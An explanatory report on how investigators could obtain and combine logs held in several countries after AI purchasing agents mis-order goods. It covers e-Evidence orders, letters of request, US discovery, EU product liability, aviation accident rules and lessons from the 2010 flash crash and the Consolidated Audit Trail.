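A company that obeys a foreign order may break its own country's law, such as the US ban on giving content to foreign governments. According to Conventus Law, orders under the e-Evidence Regulation conflict with US disclosure rules more often than with any other foreign law. The US ban allows disclosure with consent, so the hospital could consent to the release of its own prompts, but the supplier is unlikely to do the same for its instructions.

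Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article still allows transfers on other legal grounds. If an Indian court ordered the hospital to produce its request, which contained an employee's name, the hospital could not rely on the order alone. It would have to find a separate legal basis or ask the Indian authorities to go through the German government.

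China's rule is broader and covers all data, not just personal data. Article 36 of its Data Security Law forbids companies and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without the government's approval, and fines can reach 5 million yuan. If the broker had rented a server in Shanghai for its agent's memory, a Singaporean court could order the broker to produce the note while Chinese law prevented the server's host from handing it over.

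The e-Evidence Regulation has a procedure for companies caught between two laws:

1. Within 10 days of receiving the order, the company sends a reasoned objection that explains which foreign law conflicts with it. The company cannot object merely because the data are abroad or because the foreign country has no similar kind of order.
2. The authority reconsiders the order. If it wants to continue, it must ask a court in its own country to review the conflict. The company keeps the data but does not have to hand them over in the meantime.
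3. The court decides whether the foreign law really forbids the disclosure. If it does, the court weighs the interests that law protects, the links between the crime and each country, the seriousness of the offence and the consequences for the company.

The court can still uphold the order, and the company must then choose which law to break. US law offers a narrower procedure, which lets a company challenge a US order within 14 days if the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and obeying could violate the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement. A conflict with German law would not qualify, although a US court might consider it under its general powers.

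A company can ask the foreign authority to use mutual legal assistance instead. The order then comes from the company's own courts, which usually removes the conflict. The process takes months, so the company should preserve the data while it waits.

### Objections on fundamental rights

The EU's new orders are fast largely because they remove a check. Under mutual legal assistance, officials in the company's own country examine a request before the company answers it. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, points out that the new orders work without the other state's active cooperation. A company facing a 10-day deadline and a possible fine has little reason to contest an order on behalf of a customer it may not know.

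The company also cannot judge whether the order is justified. It receives a certificate that names the account, the data and the relevant criminal law, but leaves out the summary of the case and the reasons why the order is necessary and proportionate. Salgado and colleagues note that providers may therefore be unable to see defects in the order. The person whose data the authorities want has no right to object before the company hands over the data. The authorities can delay telling that person about the order, and a later challenge must go to a court in the country that issued it.

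The Regulation's main safeguard is that a judge must approve orders for traffic data and content. Where notification applies, officials in the addressee's country see the full reasons for the order. They can refuse it if it would clearly violate a fundamental right, if the law protects the data (as with a lawyer's correspondence), or, for many offences, if the conduct is not a crime there. In an emergency, they can object up to 96 hours after the notification. If they do, the issuing authorities must delete the data or restrict their use.

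These safeguards work well only if the judge who approves the order is independent. The same judge decides whether there are grounds to skip notification, so there is no outside check when a government investigates one of its own residents at home. A government that wanted to harass a journalist would probably use this kind of domestic investigation. The journalist's lawyers could challenge the order later, but only after the government had read the messages.

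Suspects can also request these orders through the issuing country's authorities. In the Horizon cases, defendants struggled to get the records that might have cleared them. If a platform in Ireland stored the broker agent's memory as part of a service offered in the EU, an accused salesperson at the supplier could ask the German authorities to obtain the note's full history. It might show that the salesperson had written something harmless and the broker agent had changed the wording.

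### A timetable for the filter case

Suppose the hospital goes to the police on day 40. The prosecutors ask for the US and UK records to be preserved on day 45, and every formal request arrives on day 60. The post-Brexit agreement between the EU and the UK gives the UK 45 days to decide on a request and another 90 to carry it out. Singapore and India have no comparable deadline, so the table uses the same ten months for them as for the United States, though either could take longer.

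| Country | Record | Route | Arrival | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | The hospital's prompts | EU production order, sent to Ireland | Day 70 | The model company deleted them on day 30 |
| US | The sales agent's instructions | Mutual legal assistance | About day 360 | A court finds no probable cause |
| UK | The supplier's account records | Mutual legal assistance | Day 195 | The money has moved to another country |
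| Singapore | The original message and the note | Mutual legal assistance | About day 360 | The broker deletes the message on day 171 |
| India | The supplier's own records | Mutual legal assistance | About day 360 | The supplier alters or deletes them |

A preservation hold on day 45 could save the sales agent's instructions even if the model company keeps records for only 30 days. The copy from the day of the message would be gone by day 21, but an agent normally sends its instructions with every call to the model, so the hold would capture every copy since day 15. Those copies would still reveal a plan to inflate orders, unless the supplier had changed the instructions soon after receiving the money.

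Assuming the broker deletes messages after six months, a Singaporean court order has to reach it by day 171, even if the records take much longer to reach Germany. The prosecutors could also ask the broker to keep the message voluntarily. The broker has good reason to agree, because the message directs suspicion towards the supplier.

The supplier has no such reason, and a letter asking it to preserve its records would warn it about the investigation. The prosecutors would do better to secure the US copy first and ask the Indian police to seize the supplier's records without notice. If the UK records show on day 195 that the money went to a fifth country, the prosecutors will need another request, and at the same ten-month pace the answer would arrive around day 495.

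## Obtaining records abroad when no crime is suspected

Suppose now that the filter order was an accident. The supplier really counts in boxes, its agent mentioned this in good faith, and the broker's agent misapplied it. The hospital still wants its money back, but European Production Orders, CLOUD Act agreements and mutual legal assistance all require a criminal investigation. So do the official requests that would stop a foreign company from deleting its logs.

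The broker may share its records voluntarily. If it refuses, the hospital needs a court, a contract that gives it access, or a public body with its own reason to investigate.

### Letters of request

The Hague Evidence Convention of 1970 lets a court in one member country request evidence from another for a civil or commercial case. All five countries in the filter case have joined. The Commonwealth's commentary on the convention points out that the request must come from a judicial authority, so the hospital has to go to court first. If it sued the supplier in Germany and needed the broker's records, the process would work like this:

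1. The hospital asks the German court to obtain the records.
2. The court writes a letter of request that describes the case and the evidence, and sends it to the authority that receives such letters in Singapore.
3. That authority passes the letter to a Singaporean court, which can compel the broker to comply, as it could in a domestic case.
4. The Singaporean authorities send the evidence to Germany.

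The convention requires countries to act "expeditiously" but sets no deadline. EU courts have 90 days to answer one another's requests under separate rules, but those rules do not apply here because the broker is outside the EU.

Article 23 lets a country refuse requests for "pre-trial discovery of documents", the practice in common-law countries of making each side hand over relevant documents before trial. Albania refuses all such requests, according to HCCH, the organisation that maintains the convention, and the Dutch Treaty Database records the same position for Argentina. Germany also refused them until 2022. It now accepts them only if, among other conditions, the letter describes each document in detail and a party to the case holds the documents. A foreign court therefore could not use such a request to get files from a German programmer who built the hospital's agent but was not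 a party to the case.

Singapore, like the UK, will order only particular documents that the letter specifies, and will not make anyone list what they hold. The hospital can specify the order for 1,200 boxes and the text that the broker's agent sent to its model beforehand, but not the note about boxes or the message that prompted it, because it doesn't know that either exists.

The hospital might therefore need two letters. Suppose it sends the first on day 60, in time to save the broker's log, and the answer takes six months. On day 240 the hospital finds the note in the model's input and asks for the original message. If the broker deletes messages after six months, it deleted this one on day 171, which was 69 days before the hospital knew to ask for it.

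The hospital could avoid the first letter by suing the broker in Singapore, where courts can order the parties to a case to produce documents. But it would have to pay for a case abroad, and its contract with the broker may require disputes to go to a different court or to private arbitration.

### US discovery for foreign cases

The United States offers a more generous route for evidence held there. Section 1782 of Title 28 of the US Code (reproduced in OpenJurist's *28 USC 1782*) lets a federal court order a person or company in its district to testify or produce documents for a foreign proceeding. A foreign court or "any interested person" can request the order, so the hospital could apply directly. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the foreign case need not have started, as long as the applicant reasonably contemplates it. Judges often approve applications within weeks, without hearing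 the other side first, but a challenge can add months.

The judge has discretion over whether to approve a request, and considers whether the foreign court could get the evidence itself, whether it would accept US help, whether the applicant is evading limits on gathering evidence at home, and how much work the request would cause. *Judicial assistance as intended* (Rubinstein, 2023) argues that section 1782 is so useful that it has lent itself to abuse. Applicants have included a detainee who sought information about a secret CIA prison from former contractors, and an investor in an arbitration.

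The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that section 1782 does not cover private commercial arbitration abroad. If the hospital's contract sent disputes with the broker to private arbitration in Singapore, the hospital could not use section 1782 for those disputes.

It would gain little anyway, because the US model company holds only the hospital's own prompts. The route would be much more useful if the broker's agent also used a US model, since the provider might then have a copy of the input containing the note. But the US law that restricts disclosure of communications to foreign governments also restricts it in civil cases. In 2011 a federal appeals court refused to let the Indian company Suzlon obtain emails from Microsoft for a fraud case in Australia, even though the account holder was not American. It is less clear whether that law protects prompts a business sends to a model. The broker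 could resolve the issue by consenting to disclosure or handing over its own copy.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives people harmed by defective products stronger rights to evidence. It makes manufacturers liable even if they were not careless. The directive, which replaces rules from 1985, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, but a correction changed it in May.)

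Under the directive, software counts as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, but information does not. A purchasing agent could therefore be a defective product, but a misleading message about pack sizes could not.

The hospital can't claim under these rules. Only natural persons can, and only for injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data they don't use for work. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for purely financial losses.

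Suppose instead that the broker's agent had made the opposite mistake and ordered 12 single filters, and that a patient was injured when the hospital ran out. The patient could sue the maker of the purchasing software. A claim would go through these steps:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read them.
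3. If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the software was defective.
4. The patient must still show that the defect caused the injury. The court presumes this too if the injury is typical of the defect. It can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove, even if the maker disclosed everything.
5. The maker can try to rebut each presumption.

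Disclosure may require a defendant to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence, according to the recitals (the introductory explanations) in the Council of the EU's text. A court could ask for a readable account of what an agent did instead of a million log lines.

The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. If the software's maker kept no logs of how its customers used it, the patient would need the broker's records and would again have to rely on the Hague Convention to get them. A court might also find that the directive does not cover the broker's software if nobody had supplied or used it in the EU.

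A company can argue that it has not failed to disclose a log it deleted after 30 days, because the log is no longer at its disposal. Courts may reject this argument if the company deleted the log to avoid a claim, but routine deletion is harder to penalise. A patient has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is liable, normally up to a limit of ten years after the product went on the market, but few companies keep agents' logs for that long.

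Under the recitals, a court should also presume a defect if a product lacks a means of logging that safety law requires. This is only a partial remedy, because the AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and a means of logging does not guarantee that anyone kept the log.

National laws may also differ at first. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three member states that had written the directive into national law (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve, including Germany, that had drafts. The drafts in Finland and Sweden use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain there.

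The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. According to EUbusiness, it would have covered companies as well as individuals, and any damage that national law recognises. In a European Parliament debate in October, Socialists and Greens supported reviving it and the centre-right opposed doing so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Even the original proposal would have been little help to the hospital, because its right to evidence covered only high-risk AI systems.

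### Access by contract

Businesses can avoid many of these problems by agreeing on access to logs before anything goes wrong. Some EU laws already require this. For example, banks and other financial firms must have the right to inspect and audit technology suppliers that support their critical functions. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their contracts give them the information they would need to defend a product liability claim.

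For the filter order, the hospital's contract with the broker could have required the broker to:

- keep its agent's inputs, outputs, memory changes and orders for at least six months, and for longer once either side reports a dispute
- hand over the records for a disputed order within five days
- require the same of every supplier it uses
- bear the loss if it can't produce the records.

If the hospital invoked this clause on day 40, it would have the broker's records by day 45, about six months sooner than with the letter of request. A neutral expert could read them first and remove other customers' prices.

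The hospital has no contract with the supplier, so without the third requirement it could demand the note from the broker but not the supplier's records of why its agent sent the message. The fourth requirement gives the broker a reason to comply, because if the broker refused to hand over the records, the hospital could claim its loss without them. The hospital might still have to enforce a judgment in Singapore.

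Large customers can negotiate such terms, but a small hospital may have to accept whatever the broker offers. The standard terms may also favour the company that runs the agent. JPMorgan, for example, makes customers bear the losses from its AI agent, according to ActuIA. Agents can also find a new supplier and place an order in seconds, before any lawyer has read the terms.

A marketplace for agents could admit only companies that agree to keep and share logs. Payment card networks do something similar by holding banks around the world to common rules, which the banks then impose on shops. A shop that wants to contest a customer's complaint must send its evidence by a deadline or lose the money.

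### How financial supervisors exchange records

A regulator that can demand records at home can sometimes obtain records held abroad through a foreign regulator. The most developed arrangement is a memorandum that IOSCO, the international organisation of securities supervisors, adopted in 2002. More than 120 authorities have signed it, including supervisors from all five countries in the filter case.

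A supervisor investigating a possible breach of securities law can ask a supervisor abroad for records sufficient to reconstruct a transaction. These include the time, price and amount, the people who owned or controlled the account, and the movement of money into and out of it. An authority must show that its own law lets it collect and share this information before it can sign the agreement that allows these requests. It can't refuse a request just because the conduct would be legal in its own country, which is a common ground for refusal in criminal cases. An enhanced 2017 version of the agreement adds powers such as obtaining telephone and internet records, but not the content of communications.

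Only supervisors can use the memorandum, and they must keep what they receive confidential except when using it for agreed purposes such as enforcement. The memorandum sets no general deadline for answers, and a supervisor can refuse a request on grounds of national interest. It does not cover the filter order, because filters are not securities. If the same agents had bought 120,000 shares instead of 1,200, the German supervisor could have asked its counterpart in Singapore for the broker's trading records. The standard records would show who bought the shares and when, but probably not the note that led the agent to buy so many.

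AI regulators could copy the list of required records and the check on each member's legal powers. They would first need the power to demand agents' logs from domestic companies, and many lack that power.

### How countries investigate air accidents together

Safety investigators have a stronger arrangement in aviation. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, sets out the rules for investigating accidents in *Annex 13* (2024) to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation. *Annex 13* requires countries to keep these investigations separate from any proceedings about blame or liability.

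The State of Occurrence must either investigate or delegate the investigation to another country, and four other countries can each send a representative. The table applies all five roles to the filter case.

| Role in Annex 13 | How a country gets the role | In the filter case |
|---|---|---|
| State of Occurrence | The accident happened there | Unclear: India, Singapore, the UK or Germany |
| State of Registry | The aircraft is on its register | None: these agents are not on a national register |
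| State of the Operator | The operator has its main place of business there | Singapore for the broker's agent, Germany for the hospital's, India for the supplier's |
| State of Design | It has jurisdiction over the designer | The US for the hospital's model; possibly others for each agent's software |
| State of Manufacture | It has jurisdiction over the company that did the final assembly | Wherever someone combined the model, program and tools |

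The representatives can examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence, suggest questions for witnesses and take part in discussions about the cause. ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigations* notes that they do not always have to travel. Any other country must provide relevant information if the investigators ask for it, and can then send a representative too. A country whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries can send an expert, who has more limited access.

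The lead country sends a draft report to the others, which usually have 30 days to comment. If the lead country disagrees with a comment, it can attach the comment to the final report so readers can see the dispute. It should publish the report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise issue an update on each anniversary of the accident.

Investigators may not release certain records for purposes other than the investigation, such as a lawsuit. These records include cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and investigators' opinions. However, a designated authority can allow disclosure if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this or future investigations.

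### Which parts would work for agents

The rights to take part in an investigation and to comment on its draft report can apply even when there is no wreckage. In the filter case, they would let German and Indian experts challenge a Singaporean finding that the hospital should have named a unit. Logs are easier to examine jointly than a physical object such as an engine, because every country can have an identical copy.

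Protecting records would need more care. Investigators could protect an engineer's interview about why the broker's software dropped suppliers' names from notes, but the hospital would still need the agent's log to claim its money. Annex 13 already allows for this distinction, since its list of protected records leaves out the raw data from a flight data recorder and countries must direct requests for records to the original source where possible. Similarly, the hospital could ask the broker for the log without seeing what the engineer told investigators.

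Choosing the lead country is harder. For accidents with no clear location, such as a crash in international waters, Annex 13 gives the lead to the State of Registry. A register of agents could settle the question in the same way, but the filter order involved three agents, which might be on three different registers.

In aviation, the country with the wreck usually also has a strong reason to investigate. In the filter case, Germany suffered the loss but has few of the records. The most useful ones are in Singapore, where there is no injured party. Germany could lead if Singapore had a duty to supply the logs. Without that duty, it would make more sense for Singapore to lead, though investigators there might be reluctant to criticise a local company.

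Custody depends most heavily on there being a wreck. Police can fence off a crash site, and people notice a crash at once. Agent records, however, may be deleted after 30 days, and the hospital took 40 days to notice the order. A treaty for agents would therefore need record-keeping rules that apply before anyone reports a failure, much as airliners must carry flight recorders before anything goes wrong.

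Aviation is beginning to face a similar problem. Since 26 November 2026, Annex 13 has covered certain remotely piloted aircraft. The evidence in an accident involving one includes the remote pilot's station and the radio link, which may be in a different country from the wreckage.

### Proposals for an AI investigation body

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a US "National Algorithms Safety Board" in 2016, modelled on the board that investigates transport accidents. CSET's later proposal for an independent agency and the plan for Utah follow the same idea. Such a body could publish the cause of a failure that a private settlement would keep secret, and warn other companies that use the same software.

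One objection is that AI failures are too numerous and varied to investigate like aircraft accidents. Aircraft accidents are rare, and investigators know what a working aircraft should do. Companies use agents for tasks as different as ordering filters and writing code, and most of the agents' mistakes are small. An investigating body could limit itself to failures that cause serious harm or reveal a fault in widely used software. The filter order alone might not qualify, but the same error at 200 brokers probably would.

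The US Cyber Safety Review Board shows what can happen to a body without strong powers. The government set it up in 2022 to review major cyberattacks, but it could not compel anyone to give evidence. In 2024 it reported on the theft of US officials' emails from Microsoft. It identified a series of avoidable errors but could not establish how the attackers had obtained the key they used. Microsoft said that, because of its retention policies, it had no logs showing the theft of the key. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

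Companies may also object to handing secrets to another agency, and victims may fear that a confidential investigation will delay their claims. Keeping the original logs available to claimants would address much of the victims' concern. A harder objection is that a national body's powers stop at the border. A US agency could question the model company but would have no authority over the broker, whose agent made the mistake.

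Even a treaty does not guarantee a completed report. Only 63% of the 203 aircraft accidents between 2019 and 2023 had one, according to IFALPA's *Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026). IATA, the airlines' association, suggests that many countries have lost the capacity to investigate because accidents are so rare. Annex 13 allows a country to delegate its investigation to another. A country with little expertise in AI could do the same, but it would have to trust the country that took over.

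### The US–China channel

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China took a more modest step, agreeing to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the channel in almost the same words. Before the summit, economic officials had discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

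Neither statement defines an incident or mentions an exchange of logs. Wu (2026) notes that the Chinese statement gives few details (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). If an agent run by a Chinese company began damaging US systems, US officials could use the channel to find out whether the Chinese government was involved and to ask for help stopping the agent. That could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding within hours. To learn why the agent did it, investigators would still need the company's records, and Chinese law forbids the company from giving them to a foreign court without the government's approval.

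## Building one timeline from many logs: the 2010 flash crash and later cases

After obtaining the records, investigators have to combine them into one sequence of events. Financial regulators have long experience of this, because trading programs have reacted to one another's orders for decades. The best documented case is the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. Two regulators with wide powers to demand records took almost five months to publish their findings. Researchers and prosecutors have since given conflicting explanations of the crash.

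### The afternoon of 6 May

The main events began in the futures market. A futures contract commits two parties to trade something later at a price they agree on now. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis to protect against a fall in the market.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises futures. The sequence below comes mostly from their final joint report, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length. The times for the faster fall and the end of the sale come from their earlier joint report, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

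| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A large investor starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| About 2:40 | Prices begin to fall much faster |
| 2:45:28 | The program has sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' waiting orders cover fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. CME's system pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
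| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| About 2:51 | The investor finishes selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

Even the time zone can be wrong. The accepted manuscript by Kirilenko and colleagues labels the 2:32 p.m. start "CT", for Central Time, which would be 3:32 Eastern, after the crash had ended. The preliminary report gives all its times in Eastern, and CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, puts the height of the crash near 1:45 p.m. Central, or 2:45 Eastern. An investigator can catch such an error by comparing the times that two sources give for the same event.

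The press identified the investor, a mutual fund company, as Waddell & Reed. Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. The target was therefore 1,800 contracts after a minute in which 20,000 were traded, and 5,400 after a minute in which 60,000 were traded.

Much of the heavy trading came from high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold anything for long. In the 14 seconds before the pause, according to the final report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. They were largely trading the same contracts among themselves. The algorithm counted each of these trades as volume, although they did not show that there were plenty of buyers, as heavy trading often does.

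The program sold its first 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes, or about 6,700 a minute. The same investor had once sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours, using a mixture of manual and automated trading that took account of price and time.

### Collecting and merging the records

US shares trade on many exchanges and private venues, so the SEC had to gather records from all of them. The CFTC had most of its trading records in one place, but still had to ask traders what they had been doing.

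| Records | Who held them | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Price, time and volume for over 19 billion shares | Exchanges and other trading venues | They do not show which investors traded |
| Best buying and selling prices for over 7,800 securities, for each exchange and millisecond | Exchanges | They leave out orders at worse prices |
| Full order books and the history of each order | Exchanges, brokers and FINRA, the brokers' regulator | Every exchange had its own list of items, names for them and file structure |
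| Individual investors' share trades | Brokers | Different brokers could know one investor by different names |
| E-mini orders and trades | CME | They do not show why anyone traded |
| Explanations and records from over 40 large futures traders | The traders, whom the CFTC ordered to answer | They depend partly on the traders' honesty |

To merge the exchanges' share records, staff had to convert them to a common format, work out which names belonged to the same investor, and check the result. They wanted a complete order book, a list of every waiting order at each moment, to see when buyers had disappeared. Prices alone would show only that the few remaining buyers were offering less.

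Some trades in the data were marked "out of sequence", meaning that the posted time was wrong and the true time was unknown. The CFTC and SEC left these out when they counted gains and losses. That was reasonable for a count of about seven million trades, but an investigator who wants to know which of two events came first may need a record with a bad timestamp, so it would be safer to keep such records in a separate list.

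By the time of the preliminary report, the CFTC had received more than 25 gigabytes of data in over 307,000 files, an average of about 80 kilobytes per file. The number of files and formats was a bigger obstacle than the amount of data.

The preliminary report came out twelve days after the crash (SEC, 2010). It gave six working hypotheses, including a link between falls in the futures and share markets, and a shortage of buyers that automated orders may have made worse. Staff had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, but did not completely rule them out. The report described the large seller without naming it, because US law generally forbids the CFTC to disclose such information about traders.

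The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final findings to 30 September, 147 days after the crash. The final report described two shortages of buyers. First, the large sale left the E-mini market short of buyers. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought E-minis and sold shares, which spread the fall to shares. Then many firms' automated systems paused because prices had moved so far, and individual shares ran short of buyers too.

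Orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", token offers to buy that traders never expected anyone to accept. Some shares sold for one cent. Shares in Procter & Gamble, one of the largest US companies, fell 36% in a few minutes. But about 98% of the trades made below the 2:40 price were within 10% of it, so an average would have hidden the worst failures.

### What the rival accounts claim

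Kirilenko and colleagues asked whether high-frequency traders had behaved differently during the crash. Their data included every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and the accounts on both sides. The times were accurate only to the second, but a sequence number gave the order of trades within each second.

Nothing in the records labelled an account as a high-frequency trader, so the researchers defined the group by its behaviour on the three days before the crash:

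1. The account traded at least 10 contracts on one of those days.
2. Its net position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of the number of contracts it had traded.
3. Its position during the day stayed close to its closing position, with a typical difference of no more than 0.5% of its trading.
4. Among the accounts that met these conditions, it was one of the 16 that made the most trades. The researchers called the others market makers.

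Using the earlier days avoided a circular result. Requiring small positions on 6 May as well would have excluded any firm that abandoned its usual strategy in the crash, and the remaining firms would have seemed to behave normally.

They then compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. When prices collapsed, this relationship changed for market makers but not for high-frequency traders. As a group, the high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500, so neither group was going to absorb a sale of 75,000.

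High-frequency traders may still have made the crash worse by trading as they did every day. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. The researchers avoid drawing causal conclusions from their comparison because prices and holdings affect each other. Similarly, the broker's agent in the filter case could still be at fault for the mistake even if it had always treated suppliers' notes this way.

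Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen gave a different account in another paper called *The Flash Crash*. They studied the large seller's own trades and the link between the E-mini and SPY, a fund that follows the same index. Arbitrageurs normally keep the two prices close by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen explains that prices in different markets stopped matching just before the crash, and that the shares affected first were the first to crash. At the widest gap, E-minis were on sale for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. The seller made most of its trades after the link between the two markets had broken, when it could reach only the buyers in the futures market. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the value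 of the sale.

Menkveld and Yueshen describe the seller as a victim of the crash, whereas the joint report treats the sale as the trigger. The accounts also seem to disagree about arbitrage. The joint report says it spread the fall, while Menkveld and Yueshen say it stopped working. These claims could both be true at different moments, so whether they conflict depends on timing. Menkveld and Yueshen's abstract calls the evidence for the breakdown "suggestive" and does not settle why the arbitrageurs stopped.

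Researchers also disputed how the seller placed its orders. A market order trades immediately at the best price available, while a limit order sets a worst acceptable price and may not trade immediately. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller never placed an order that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the seller's trades, found that half its orders were market orders. The seller's own records are much better evidence on this point than anything an outsider could infer from prices.

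*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* supports the view that the sale was large enough to cause the crash. It compares the sale with those in four other episodes, including the crashes of 1929 and 1987, and adjusts for how quickly each market normally does business. After that adjustment, sales that had seemed small are exceptionally large. This makes the joint report's explanation plausible, but the investor and others had made hedging trades of similar size before without such a crash. If the sale was the trigger, its speed and the nervous market that day must also have mattered.

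CME Group argued that its futures market was deeper and more orderly than the share market, because at the height of the crash the E-mini's price range over a minute was sometimes only a fifth as wide as SPY's. The joint report, by contrast, described a futures market that had nearly run out of buyers. CME compared futures with shares at the same moment, while the joint report compared the futures market with how it had been that morning, so they could both be right if the futures market was very thin and the share market thinner still. CME also had a commercial reason to choose the comparison that favoured its own exchange.

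### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, US authorities announced charges against Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from a family home in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. Other traders who see the orders may think that many people want to sell.

The authorities said that Sarao's program had kept $170 million to $200 million of sell orders in the market on the day of the crash. It moved them whenever the price changed, so they stayed close to the market price but rarely traded. At times they made up more than a fifth of all visible E-mini sell orders. The authorities argued that this had contributed to the imbalance behind the crash.

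The joint report did not mention Sarao. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have found his pattern of false orders, because their data contained only orders that traded. The CFTC had order book data in 2010, but a false order looks like a genuine one until someone examines how often the same trader moves and cancels orders.

According to the CFTC, Sarao switched the program off at about 2:40, as the steepest fall was beginning. His false orders were therefore gone during the worst minutes, though they might already have discouraged buyers. Researchers who rebuilt the complete order book to the millisecond thought Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, but they attached strong caveats to any claim about its cause.

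Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. In 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. The plea did not settle what caused the crash, because a prosecutor can prove spoofing without showing that it moved the market.

| Account | Main evidence | Explanation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint report | Records from both markets and answers from traders | A large, fast sale exhausted the buyers | It could not show what would have happened without the sale |
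| Kirilenko and colleagues | Every E-mini trade, by account | Intermediaries could not absorb the sale | No orders that failed to trade |
| Menkveld and Yueshen | The seller's trades and prices in linked markets | Arbitrage broke down and left the seller with too few buyers | No firm evidence of why it broke down |
| Case against Sarao | Orders that Sarao placed, moved and cancelled | False orders added to the imbalance | The conviction did not require proof that they caused the crash |

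An investigator who saw only the executed trades would have had no reason to suspect Sarao. In an agent network, the equivalent of a cancelled order might be an offer that one agent withdrew after another had seen it. The offer would not appear in the final contract, but it could explain why the other agent agreed to the price.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC responded by requiring companies to link their records every day, before anyone needs to investigate. Its staff were already working on a proposal when the crash happened. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan for carrying it out in 2016, but the exchanges missed deadlines and replaced the contractor building the system. Brokers did not begin reporting until 2020.

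The preliminary report had promised regulators most of the data in real time. The final rule gives companies until 8 a.m. the next trading day. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) then links an order in this way:

1. A broker receives a customer's order, gives it an identifier and reports it with a code for the account.
2. If the broker passes the order to another broker, it attaches a routing identifier. Both brokers report that identifier.
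3. The second broker sends the order to an exchange with a new routing identifier, which it and the exchange both report.
4. The central system matches the reports from each handover and gives the whole chain a single identifier.
5. If a report has no match, the system returns it as an error. The company normally has until the third trading day to correct it.

Distributed tracing requires every company to pass on the same identifier, but CAT requires only that each pair of neighbours share one, because a central body joins the pairs. In the filter case, the hospital and the broker could share one number, and the broker and the supplier another. The supplier would not learn who the hospital was, but an investigator with both companies' reports could follow the order from the hospital to the supplier. CAT also requires brokers to report which customers' orders they have combined into a larger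 one, which solves the problem of a batch with several causes.

The daily error checks are as valuable as the identifiers. After the flash crash, staff discovered mismatched names and formats while trying to explain what had happened. Under CAT, a broker that reports the wrong routing identifier learns of the error within days, while its staff can still find the right one.

Each customer also has a code that stays the same across brokers, so regulators can see that orders placed through five brokers came from one person. The original plan would have stored names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. Critics objected to a government-mandated database of everyone's trades, which would also attract hackers. In 2020 the SEC let the system replace Social Security numbers with codes. In 2025 it exempted brokers from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most individual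 US investors. Regulators can still link the orders, but to find out who placed them, they have to ask a broker.

Some investors argue that even the reduced system is an unlawful search, and a group of them sued the SEC in 2024. Their objection would be stronger against a register of everything people's agents do, because agents' logs reveal more about a person than records of share trades do.

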